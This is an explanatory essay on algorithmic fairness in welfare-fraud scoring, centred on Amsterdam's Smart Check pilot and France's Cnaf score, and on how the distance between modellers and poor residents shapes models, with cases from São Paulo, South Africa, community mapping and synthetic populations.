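The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators reexamined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for each group and calculated four measures of fairness.

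| Measure | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate: share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly on all groups. By that measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than those with it, and people with a "non-Western" nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

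The city's measure can be equal for both groups even when non-Dutch applicants who gave no cause for investigation are more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this sample worth investigating, and 47 percent of the Dutch ones. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 10 percent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 10 of every 40 non-Dutch applicants who gave no cause for investigation (25 percent), but 10 of every 53 such Dutch applicants (19 percent).

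The city examined caseworkers' decisions in the same way and found the opposite bias. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the data scientists gave some training files more weight than others. Suppose there are 100 files from "non-Western" applicants, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 from Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating. A standard method gives each of the 60 files a weight of 0.83 and each of the 40 a weight of 1.25, so that each set counts as 50 files. It weights the remaining files so that they also count as 50 in each group. In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of files worth investigating, so a variable that only reflects nationality is less useful for prediction. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the city needs to know it to set the weights.

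After the reweighting, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and people without children grew, as did the gap in the false discovery rate. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous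 bias. The project manager had wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing, but admitted that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for an outside consultancy.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project before any of these results existed. The city presented its plans in late 2021 and, after hearing the council's objections, cut the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

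A hypothetical example supports the council's point about proportion. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80 percent of the fraud and has a false positive rate of 10 percent flags 24 fraudulent applications and 97 others. About four out of five people it flags are innocent of fraud, even though the model is quite accurate. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common and can leave people in debt later.

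### Whether a fair score is possible

Amsterdam followed most of the advice that experts give on responsible AI and still failed, and some critics conclude that nobody can make such scoring fair. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting for bias against one group can hide unfairness within it. For example, a model might score 100 applicants from each of four groups and wrongly flag 5 Dutch men, 15 Dutch women, 15 non-Dutch men and 5 non-Dutch women. The rate of wrongful flags is 10 percent for men, women, Dutch applicants and non-Dutch applicants, but a Dutch woman is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a Dutch man. A city can check more combinations of traits, but each contains fewer people, so chance makes the results less reliable.

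When groups differ in their error rates, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every measure of bias at once. Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, because a more accurate model could improve on several of them together. This mathematical conflict also applies to any other way of picking people on suspicion, including by caseworkers, so it is not a reason to prefer caseworkers to a model.

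Much of the failure had ordinary causes. More than half of the cases in the training files were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of recipients, so a cut-off suited to the files was probably too low for real applicants. Raising it would have meant fewer investigations. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large in almost one trial out of five.

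The measurements also depend on investigators' opinions about which applications deserved a closer look, and the city admitted these were subjective. If investigators were stricter with some applicants, the model's wrong flags for those applicants would count as correct. A fairer test would include a random sample of applications that two investigators judge independently, without seeing the score or the applicant's name.

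The Smart Check pilot shows that one model failed and that a fairness test on old files is weak evidence of how a model will treat new applicants. It does not rule out a fair model, but neither Dutch city has produced a successful example. Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at finding problems, so the city had no gain to weigh against the risk of bias.

Stopping the pilot returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, calls this a decision in itself. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. One reason is scale, because a single fault in a model affects every applicant, while caseworkers differ from one another. But this is a reason to examine caseworkers as well. Anke van der Vliet,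 a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### France's family benefits score

France's national family benefits agency, Cnaf, scores households to help choose which files to check. According to Lighthouse Reports, Cnaf once confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the agency's implicit decision in a dispute over the algorithm. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that ten more organisations joined in January 2026. The group also says that Cnaf recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in an internal study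 from 2025. The claimants have given the study to the court and want the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

The agency began using a new model at the start of 2026 and published its source code on 15 January, but La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that the internal study covered the new model as well as the old one. The claimants also argue that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination by sex, since most single parents are women. The Conseil d'État had not ruled at the time of the February filing, so the finding of discriminatory effects is still the agency's own, as reported by the claimants.

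French welfare claimants now receive income forms that the authorities have already filled in. Minutes from the ethics committee of the welfare agency, published by Cnaf (2025), record that a household which reports €150 less than the form shows on at least two quarterly forms becomes 2.9 times as likely to be selected by the model. The agency's data suggest that most such reports are wrong, so checking them is reasonable. But a household that correctly fixes an error on its form faces the same higher risk of a check.

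An ethics working group warned the agency that courts might treat its score as an automated decision, even though a person intervenes, if the score determines the outcome in practice. According to the minutes of the meeting (Cnaf, 2025), the Council of Europe has invited governments since 2017 to abandon such targeting, which would mean choosing files at random or justifying any targeting very rigorously.

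Random selection gives everyone with a correct file the same chance of a needless check, so the false positive rates of all groups are equal on average. It also finds fewer errors per check, perhaps 21 in every 100 instead of 32 if Rotterdam's figures are a guide. An agency could choose some files by score and others at random, which would also give it an unbiased sample for testing the score. French officials have a strong financial reason to keep targeting, since Cnaf reports that its checks found €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. That total covers all kinds of checks and predates the new model, so it does not show how much the score contributes. Cnaf (2026) describes the score as one of three main ways of choosing files, alongside inconsistencies found by its computers, its staff or outsiders.

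De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. The French agency already uses its data similarly, in campaigns to tell people about benefits such as the *prime d'activité*, an income supplement for low earners. Anyone it contacts by mistake receives an unnecessary message instead of an investigation.

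## The distance between modellers and residents

A data scientist can score thousands of welfare claimants without meeting any of them. Critics often blame this distance for bad models, but "distance" can mean several things.

Social distance depends on who becomes a modeller. Someone with a doctorate and a secure salary may never have claimed a benefit or lived on an estate that a city wants to redevelop. Practical distance is a lack of contact with the place, as when an analyst knows a street only from a spreadsheet or a satellite image. Institutional distance arises when an organisation divides the work so that the people who build a model, the people who use it and the people it describes never meet. In the invented example of Karim, the clerk who registered him had no say in what happened to his estate, and the committee that chose renovation never met him.

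Modellers can be distant from residents in one way and close in another. An analyst who grew up on a housing estate may still work entirely from a spreadsheet, while Charles Booth, who was wealthy, had investigators walk the streets he mapped.

### The argument against distance

The argument has five steps:

1. Every model leaves something out.
2. Deciding what it can safely leave out takes knowledge of the place and of people's lives there.
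3. Most people who model poor areas lack that knowledge.
4. Ready-made data and software let them finish the work without acquiring it.
5. They therefore leave out things that matter, do not notice, and never have to answer to the people affected.

The computational scientists who coined "data-driven new essentialism" in 2025 criticise their own field, which they call the "Engineering-Economy Complex", meaning computational research that borrows its methods from engineering and mainstream economics and aims to produce solutions. In their view, such research takes the economic system for granted and looks for remedies within it. They partly blame the researchers' backgrounds, writing that universities are overwhelmingly white, wealthy, male and Western, and so lack a collective experience of oppression. Better-off people, including academics, also benefit from segregation, for example through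 better schools, which gives them less reason to question it.

One of these scientists asked, in a lecture on Schelling's model, whether people could misuse its results to play down systemic racism. The lecturer called the question irrelevant to the subject, and none of the roughly 70 other students pursued it.

They want modellers to ask, before starting, what the problem is, what shows that it is a problem, for whom it is one, and who benefits if nothing changes. Modellers should also ask how they sorted people into groups, what they assume about people's choices, and how they will judge whether a result is good.

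These questions can change what a team builds. For Karim, the problem with unemployment on his estate is that he needs a job, while for a homeowner across the canal it may be the effect on house prices. A model that identifies which estates lower nearby house prices would serve the homeowner, and a city could use it to justify renovation. A model of why registered job seekers fail to find work would be more likely to lead to a job centre.

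However, modellers who question only themselves also judge their own answers, and they cannot list omissions they don't know about. In 2025, two other researchers proposed that people who study cities with big data should publish a statement of where, why and by whom each study was done. Readers would learn something about the modeller from this statement, but not what is missing from the model.

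### How well the steps hold up

A case from São Paulo supports the claim that modellers need local knowledge to choose what to leave out of a model. The city has few rain gauges, and researchers working with Brazil's disaster-monitoring centre hoped to fill the gaps with Twitter messages about rain. For the city as a whole, the messages improved the models that predict water flow. The researchers then compared the messages with weather radar in each neighbourhood between November 2016 and June 2017. The messages followed the rain fairly well in the wealthy centre but hardly at all on the poor outskirts.

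Many people from the outskirts work in the centre, and most people post during the day, so there were many posts about rain in the centre and few about rain in the outskirts. Neither the number of residents nor access to mobile phones explained the difference. Residents could have told the researchers where they spent their days. A flood warning system that relied on these posts would have worked worst in the poorest areas.

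But the researchers found the problem by using radar, which is as remote from the residents as Twitter. Errors made at a distance can be noticed if an independent measurement exists and somebody makes the comparison. Often nobody does, as with the unused test in Rotterdam's welfare model.

The claim that modellers lack relevant experience is plausible on average, but there are exceptions. The critics of the Engineering-Economy Complex write that they had faced segregation in their own neighbourhoods and schools, and that Schelling's model at first attracted them as an explanation for it. James Sakoda, Schelling's forerunner, was one of the Japanese Americans whom the US government imprisoned during the Second World War. His model grew out of three years of observing the unequal dealings between detainees and camp staff. His experience shaped what he wanted to explain, but his method is so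 similar to Schelling's that a reader could hardly infer that experience from the model's rules.

Nor does experience of segregation prevent mistakes about how a model works, since the same critics misdescribed the Leefbaarometer's survey of residents.

The step about ready-made data is the easiest to confirm. *Perceiving exposure segregation with open urban imagery* (2026) studies segregation in 31 American metropolitan areas and represents each of 10,030 census tracts by 40 street-level photographs from Google and seven satellite images. Collecting these data did not require visiting the tracts. Easily available data also influence which cities researchers study. The two researchers who proposed the statements searched a database of publications for city names together with the word "City". London, Tokyo and New York together had 130,000 results, while Bogotá, Nairobi, Tehran, Beijing and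 Berlin had fewer than 5,000 each. The count is rough, partly because "New York City" contains the search word, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference.

### Why officials want distance

Distance can also be an advantage. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), the historian of science Theodore Porter restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers*, where he calls quantification a "technology of distance". People who know and trust each other can settle matters by judgment, but strangers see such decisions as arbitrary, so officials under suspicion turn to rules and numbers that outsiders can check. Porter sees heavy reliance on calculation as a sign of weakness. An elite, in his sense, is free to use discretion, whereas accountants must follow rules because courts and regulators do not trust them to interpret a company's figures.

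His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences and waterways. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and rarely looked closely at its calculations. In 1936 a law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Electricity companies opposed public power from dams, and railways opposed canals. Both sent representatives to hearings to ask how the Corps had forecast freight or chosen an interest rate. They won few of these disputes, but they forced the Corps to spell out its methods.

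Rivalry inside the government pushed the process further. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. They calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open dispute lasted more than a decade. To avoid similar disputes, the government moved towards uniform methods and recruited economists to apply them.

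Poor neighbourhoods can benefit from a rule that allocates funding by a published deprivation index. A council that must fund the most deprived areas cannot easily give the money to a councillor's friends instead, and officials can point to the figures when they refuse a powerful applicant. Distance makes this possible, because officials need not know or like the residents who receive the money.

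Porter explains why officials adopt numbers, but he doesn't claim that the numbers are impartial. The two Kings River calculations disagreed, although both were quantitative. He also notes that calculation that looks routine conceals many judgments, and that standard measures move power away from people close to the case. School tests strengthened principals against teachers, although they also reassured parents who suspected unfair treatment. A fraud score may similarly strengthen a welfare department's managers against its caseworkers. Whether claimants gain depends on how fair the caseworkers were, and on whether claimants can see and challenge the score, as the railways challenged the Corps.

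Numbers can also mislead the officials who rely on them. In his later article *Our touching faith in numbers*, Porter argues that data are often far from a solid foundation, and that in complex science researchers may need a model to determine the values of the data. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic a government could lower its recorded number of cases by testing fewer people. Similarly, a city could lower its registered unemployment by making it harder to register.

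### Insiders and scale

People close to a situation have prejudices and interests too, as the bias among Amsterdam's caseworkers showed.

Trust in inside knowledge also has an undemocratic history. Porter cites the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play, who wrote in 1885 that states with a hereditary aristocracy hardly needed statistics, because aristocrats grew up to govern and could do so almost by instinct. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott wrote in 1947 that a butler or an observant housemaid had the advantage over a rationalist who knew only the surface of a tradition. Like both men, critics who want residents to shape models are defending knowledge that comes from living inside a way of life, but Le Play's insiders were the rulers. A city that gives weight to experience has to decide whose experience counts, because homeowners who want fewer poor tenants also have local knowledge.

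Another objection is that nobody can know every place personally. A researcher who spent one working day in each of the 10,030 tracts in the American image study would need about 40 years, and the first notes would be out of date before the last were written. A national government that wants to compare neighbourhoods has to use a common measure that ignores much of what residents know. This is a good reason to use abstract measures, but it does not justify having no contact with the places being measured. A team could compute a measure for all tracts, visit 50 chosen at random, and report how often the measure and the visit disagreed.

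### The South African townships

South Africa's apartheid governments moved Black, Coloured and Indian people (the official racial labels) out of urban areas into townships on the outskirts, where they received small plots of uniform size. Parliament repealed the apartheid laws in 1991, but the pattern is still visible from the air. The 2011 census data hid it because Statistics South Africa, which divided the country into 103,576 small areas and gave each one of 11 land uses, labelled both townships and wealthy suburbs "formal residential". The government uses the census to allocate public spending, and the shared label conceals which areas lack clinics and schools, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024).

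Raesetje Sefala, a computer scientist who grew up in a township in Limpopo province, set out to separate townships from other formal residential areas. Satellite images alone were not enough, as Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021) explain in *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*. The team listed all 1,655 larger places that contained "formal residential" areas and recruited ten graduate students, two from KwaZulu-Natal and one from each of the other eight provinces. Every student reviewed the whole list and marked the places they believed to be townships, often after asking relatives or people who lived there. The team labelled a place a township if at least three students had marked it, or if one had and a source such as Wikipedia also described it as one.

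This is a clever and inexpensive way to bring in local knowledge at national scale, though the knowledge is less local than it first appears. In eight provinces only one of the ten students had grown up there, so at least two of the three votes had to come from students from elsewhere. If only the local student recognised a township and no other list included it, it stayed labelled a suburb. Sefala and colleagues consider townships mistaken for suburbs the most likely error.

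The next step was to teach a program to recognise each kind of area. Accuracy, the share of pixels that the program labels correctly, is a poor guide here. If 97 percent of the land has no buildings, a program that labels everything "empty" is right 97 percent of the time and has learned nothing. The team therefore also used Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

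The lazy program in this example has a kappa of 0, and a perfect one has a kappa of 1. The table shows how the results improved as the team changed the labels.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 12 classes, from the official land-use areas | 61% | 0.02 |
| 12 classes, combined with the locations of buildings | 93% | 0.63 |
| 4 classes, combined with the locations of buildings | 96% | 0.76 |

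The building locations came from a dataset of 12.5 million points that the state electricity company and a research council had made from images, without fieldwork. Its errors give some idea of how practical distance affects accuracy. In checks of samples from towns, at most 1.2 percent of the points were false positives, compared with 17.4 percent in one rural sample.

The last improvement in the table came from merging classes that look alike from above. Sefala and colleagues put suburbs, smallholdings and farms into "wealthy", and townships, informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters into "non wealthy". Unlike the census labels, the final labels separate townships from suburbs, but they no longer separate townships from villages. They also introduce new errors. A farm worker's cottage counts as wealthy because it stands on a farm, and a prosperous family in a township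 counts as non-wealthy, although the team acknowledges that some townships now have wealthy households. The team accepted these errors to get categories that a program can distinguish, much as the census had accepted others to get categories suited to land use.

The result is still an improvement for this purpose, because the difference between townships and suburbs is the one that apartheid created. The method also transferred well. When the researchers trained a program on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, the average kappa was 0.77. A preliminary comparison for Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, estimated that about 60 percent of the empty land built on between 2011 and 2017 became wealthy housing and about 30 percent non-wealthy housing. Nobody could check that estimate because there were no labels for 2017, though other studies found similar trends.

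A more common approach uses far less local knowledge. For Lahore, Pakistan, *SLUM-i* (2026) used an official registry of informal settlements, and two annotators outlined 266 of them on Google Earth images. They settled disagreements by jointly reviewing local indicators and municipal records. This is careful work, but settlements that officials never registered may be missing, and a new map would be most useful for those.

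MIT Technology Review reports that a South African research council was using Sefala's data to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. This use is promising, but it is not yet evidence that any township received more money. DAIR, the non-profit institute where Sefala works, now shows the labels on a public map and lets people report a neighbourhood with the wrong label. This reduces institutional distance, since residents can correct the modeller directly, but it also carries a risk. The researchers at first gave the data only to approved applicants, because they feared that insurers, lenders or armed forces might use such images against poor areas.

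### Interviews with people whom algorithms sort

Calzati (2025), in *From Data Governance to Data Ethics*, summarises a study in which he and colleagues interviewed Syrian refugees in Estonia and Turkey, as well as data experts. The interviews covered algorithms that decide where refugees may settle, police risk scores, and online recommendations and advertisements. The refugees were used to the commercial systems and felt they could use them to shape their own lives, but they saw the settlement and police systems as rigid, technocratic and more likely to discriminate. The researchers proposed that officials, data experts and refugees revise such decisions together as circumstances change.

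The interviews record perceptions, so they don't show whether the settlement algorithm made worse decisions than an official would have. The researchers interpreted the answers using Michel Foucault's theory of how states govern people, which may have sharpened the contrast between state and commercial systems.

A companion study found less hostility to a product that came from much further away. Developers in Canada trained a phone app to detect signs that a newborn lacks oxygen, using 1,389 recordings of crying babies from a Mexican database. The app was then tested in Nigeria, where parents, medical staff and data experts neither welcomed nor rejected it in advance but judged it by their own concerns and expertise. One explanation is that refugees can't ignore a decision about where to live the way parents can ignore an app. If so, people may object less to a modeller's distance than to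 having no way to refuse or correct the result.

### Maps made with residents

Community mapping tries to remove the practical distance between modellers and residents by collecting data in poor neighbourhoods, sometimes with residents as the mappers. A 2019 comparison of four projects, in Nairobi, Pune, Chennai and the Indonesian city of Solo, found that poor residents gained but other people gained more.

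In some places, the problem had been too little data rather than too much, and better maps helped. In Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi, the district education officer had expected about 100 schools, but the map showed more than 330. In Chennai, officials had no data on where people lived, so they had planned public toilets on land the government happened to own. The maps also changed some officials' opinion of the areas, and residents felt more like legitimate citizens when they saw their streets on a map.

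Only the Kibera project used residents to collect the data. Elsewhere, students or staff collected it, and in all four cities mostly outside professionals processed the data and drew the maps. These professionals gained skills, contacts and influence, and the organisations that ran the projects gained most. In Solo, richer residents dominated the neighbourhood meetings that used small atlases to set spending priorities, and a disproportionate share of the money went to the less poor areas.

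Officials also decided how far to follow the maps. Chennai built 15 homeless shelters where the data had shown a need for 75. In Pune, powerful councillors had been directing money to their own wards, so a local organisation used the data to draw up a budget based on need, which politicians then reversed. About 40 percent of the city's people lived in slums, but slum improvement received 10 percent of the budget. Unlike the Corps of Engineers, which could not ignore its ratio because Congress had written it into law, Pune's councillors could set the map aside.

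Some residents did not want to close the distance. Schools and pharmacies in Kibera feared the authorities would shut them down if they appeared on a map, and some settlements in Chennai refused to take part because they expected evictions. The Chennai project left out the locations of informal waste-pickers to protect them. In Kibera, the organisers collected no data on demolitions because they expected protests, a violent response and the closure of their organisation. Distance from the state can protect people without secure rights, and a modeller who removes that distance makes a decision on their behalf.

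The comparison concludes that such projects probably increase relative inequality even though poor residents gain. Suppose, for example, that a city spends 10 per head in its slums and 30 elsewhere, and after a mapping project it spends 12 and 36. Slum residents have gained 2, but the gap has grown from 20 to 24. Measured as a ratio, however, inequality is unchanged at three to one. The four projects provided no such figures, and the researchers admit that they cannot measure the effect exactly from their evidence. They interviewed nine senior people from the organisations that ran the projects, and relied on evaluations and other studies for the rest. One of the two researchers worked for the group that took over the Chennai project. The findings are credible partly because they are unflattering to these organisations, but residents might have judged the results differently.

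The São Paulo researchers have moved in the same direction since the Twitter study. In a later project, pupils measure rain with gauges made from plastic bottles and discuss why their area floods. More than 40 schools across Brazil have used the method. The pupils provide measurements from places with few official instruments. They also learn what the data are for, while residents who only answer a survey seldom learn this.

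### Simulated residents

When residents are hard to reach, a modeller can build a synthetic population, a list of invented people whose combined characteristics match a census or survey. Cottineau-Mugadza (2026) presents one for the Paris region in *Synthetic populations, synthetic cities and the spatio-temporal effects of urban inequality*. The population has about 8.77 million agents in 8,325 one-kilometre squares, and combines data from the census, a travel survey and two surveys of health and nutrition. Each agent has a night-time, daytime and evening location.

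The team used the agents to study how segregation affects healthy eating over six simulated years. Some runs used the observed locations of people's homes and daytime destinations, while others assigned homes or destinations at random. Random assignment mixed people more and reduced the difference in diet between the most and least educated. People's observed daytime movements made the difference larger than residential segregation alone did. The modellers' distance from residents is useful here, because no government could rehouse millions of people at random.

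It is harder to say how well the agents match real Parisians. As in the Bradford simulation, the team chose settings that fitted the observed figures, so the match is not an independent test. The agents belong to 18 groups, defined by age, education and gender, with an average of nearly half a million people in each. Their starting habits depend on their group. The groups are not divided by income or origin, though some agents have limits such as a tight budget. Cottineau-Mugadza notes that the model also omits other factors, including people's surroundings and turning points in their lives. Even if a group's average is accurate, it may therefore poorly represent a woman in that group who has just lost her job and lives far from a market.

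Such errors tend to affect people with several disadvantages. Suppose a small area has 100 households, and the census reports that 40 have a low income and 30 are single-parent families, but not how many are both. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 30. A program that treats the two as unrelated creates 0.40 × 30 = 12 households that are both. If the true figure is 25, the simulation matches every published total but misses 13 of the 25 poor single-parent households. Modellers usually borrow the overlap from a larger survey, which helps, but gives the area the survey's typical pattern instead of its own. The Paris team calls for simulated populations with more dimensions, built on detailed registers where countries have them. These would reduce the problem but require more personal data about residents.

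A planner can also ask a language model to answer a consultation as if it were a resident. The answers are fluent and cheap, and they may help the planner draft better questions for real people. But if a model's output reflects the reputation of a place's name, as GPT-4o-mini's neighbourhood safety ratings seemed to, its answers might well describe that reputation instead of daily life there.

If simulated answers match residents' real answers on average, that is only weak evidence that the simulation is safe to use. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 residents, 800 support a redevelopment plan, and a language model asked to imitate the residents also gives 80 percent support. But the plan would end the leases of 100 tenants, who would lose their homes, and only 20 of them support it. If the model gives 80 percent support for the tenants too, it overstates their support by 60 points, and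 the planner can find this out only by asking them.
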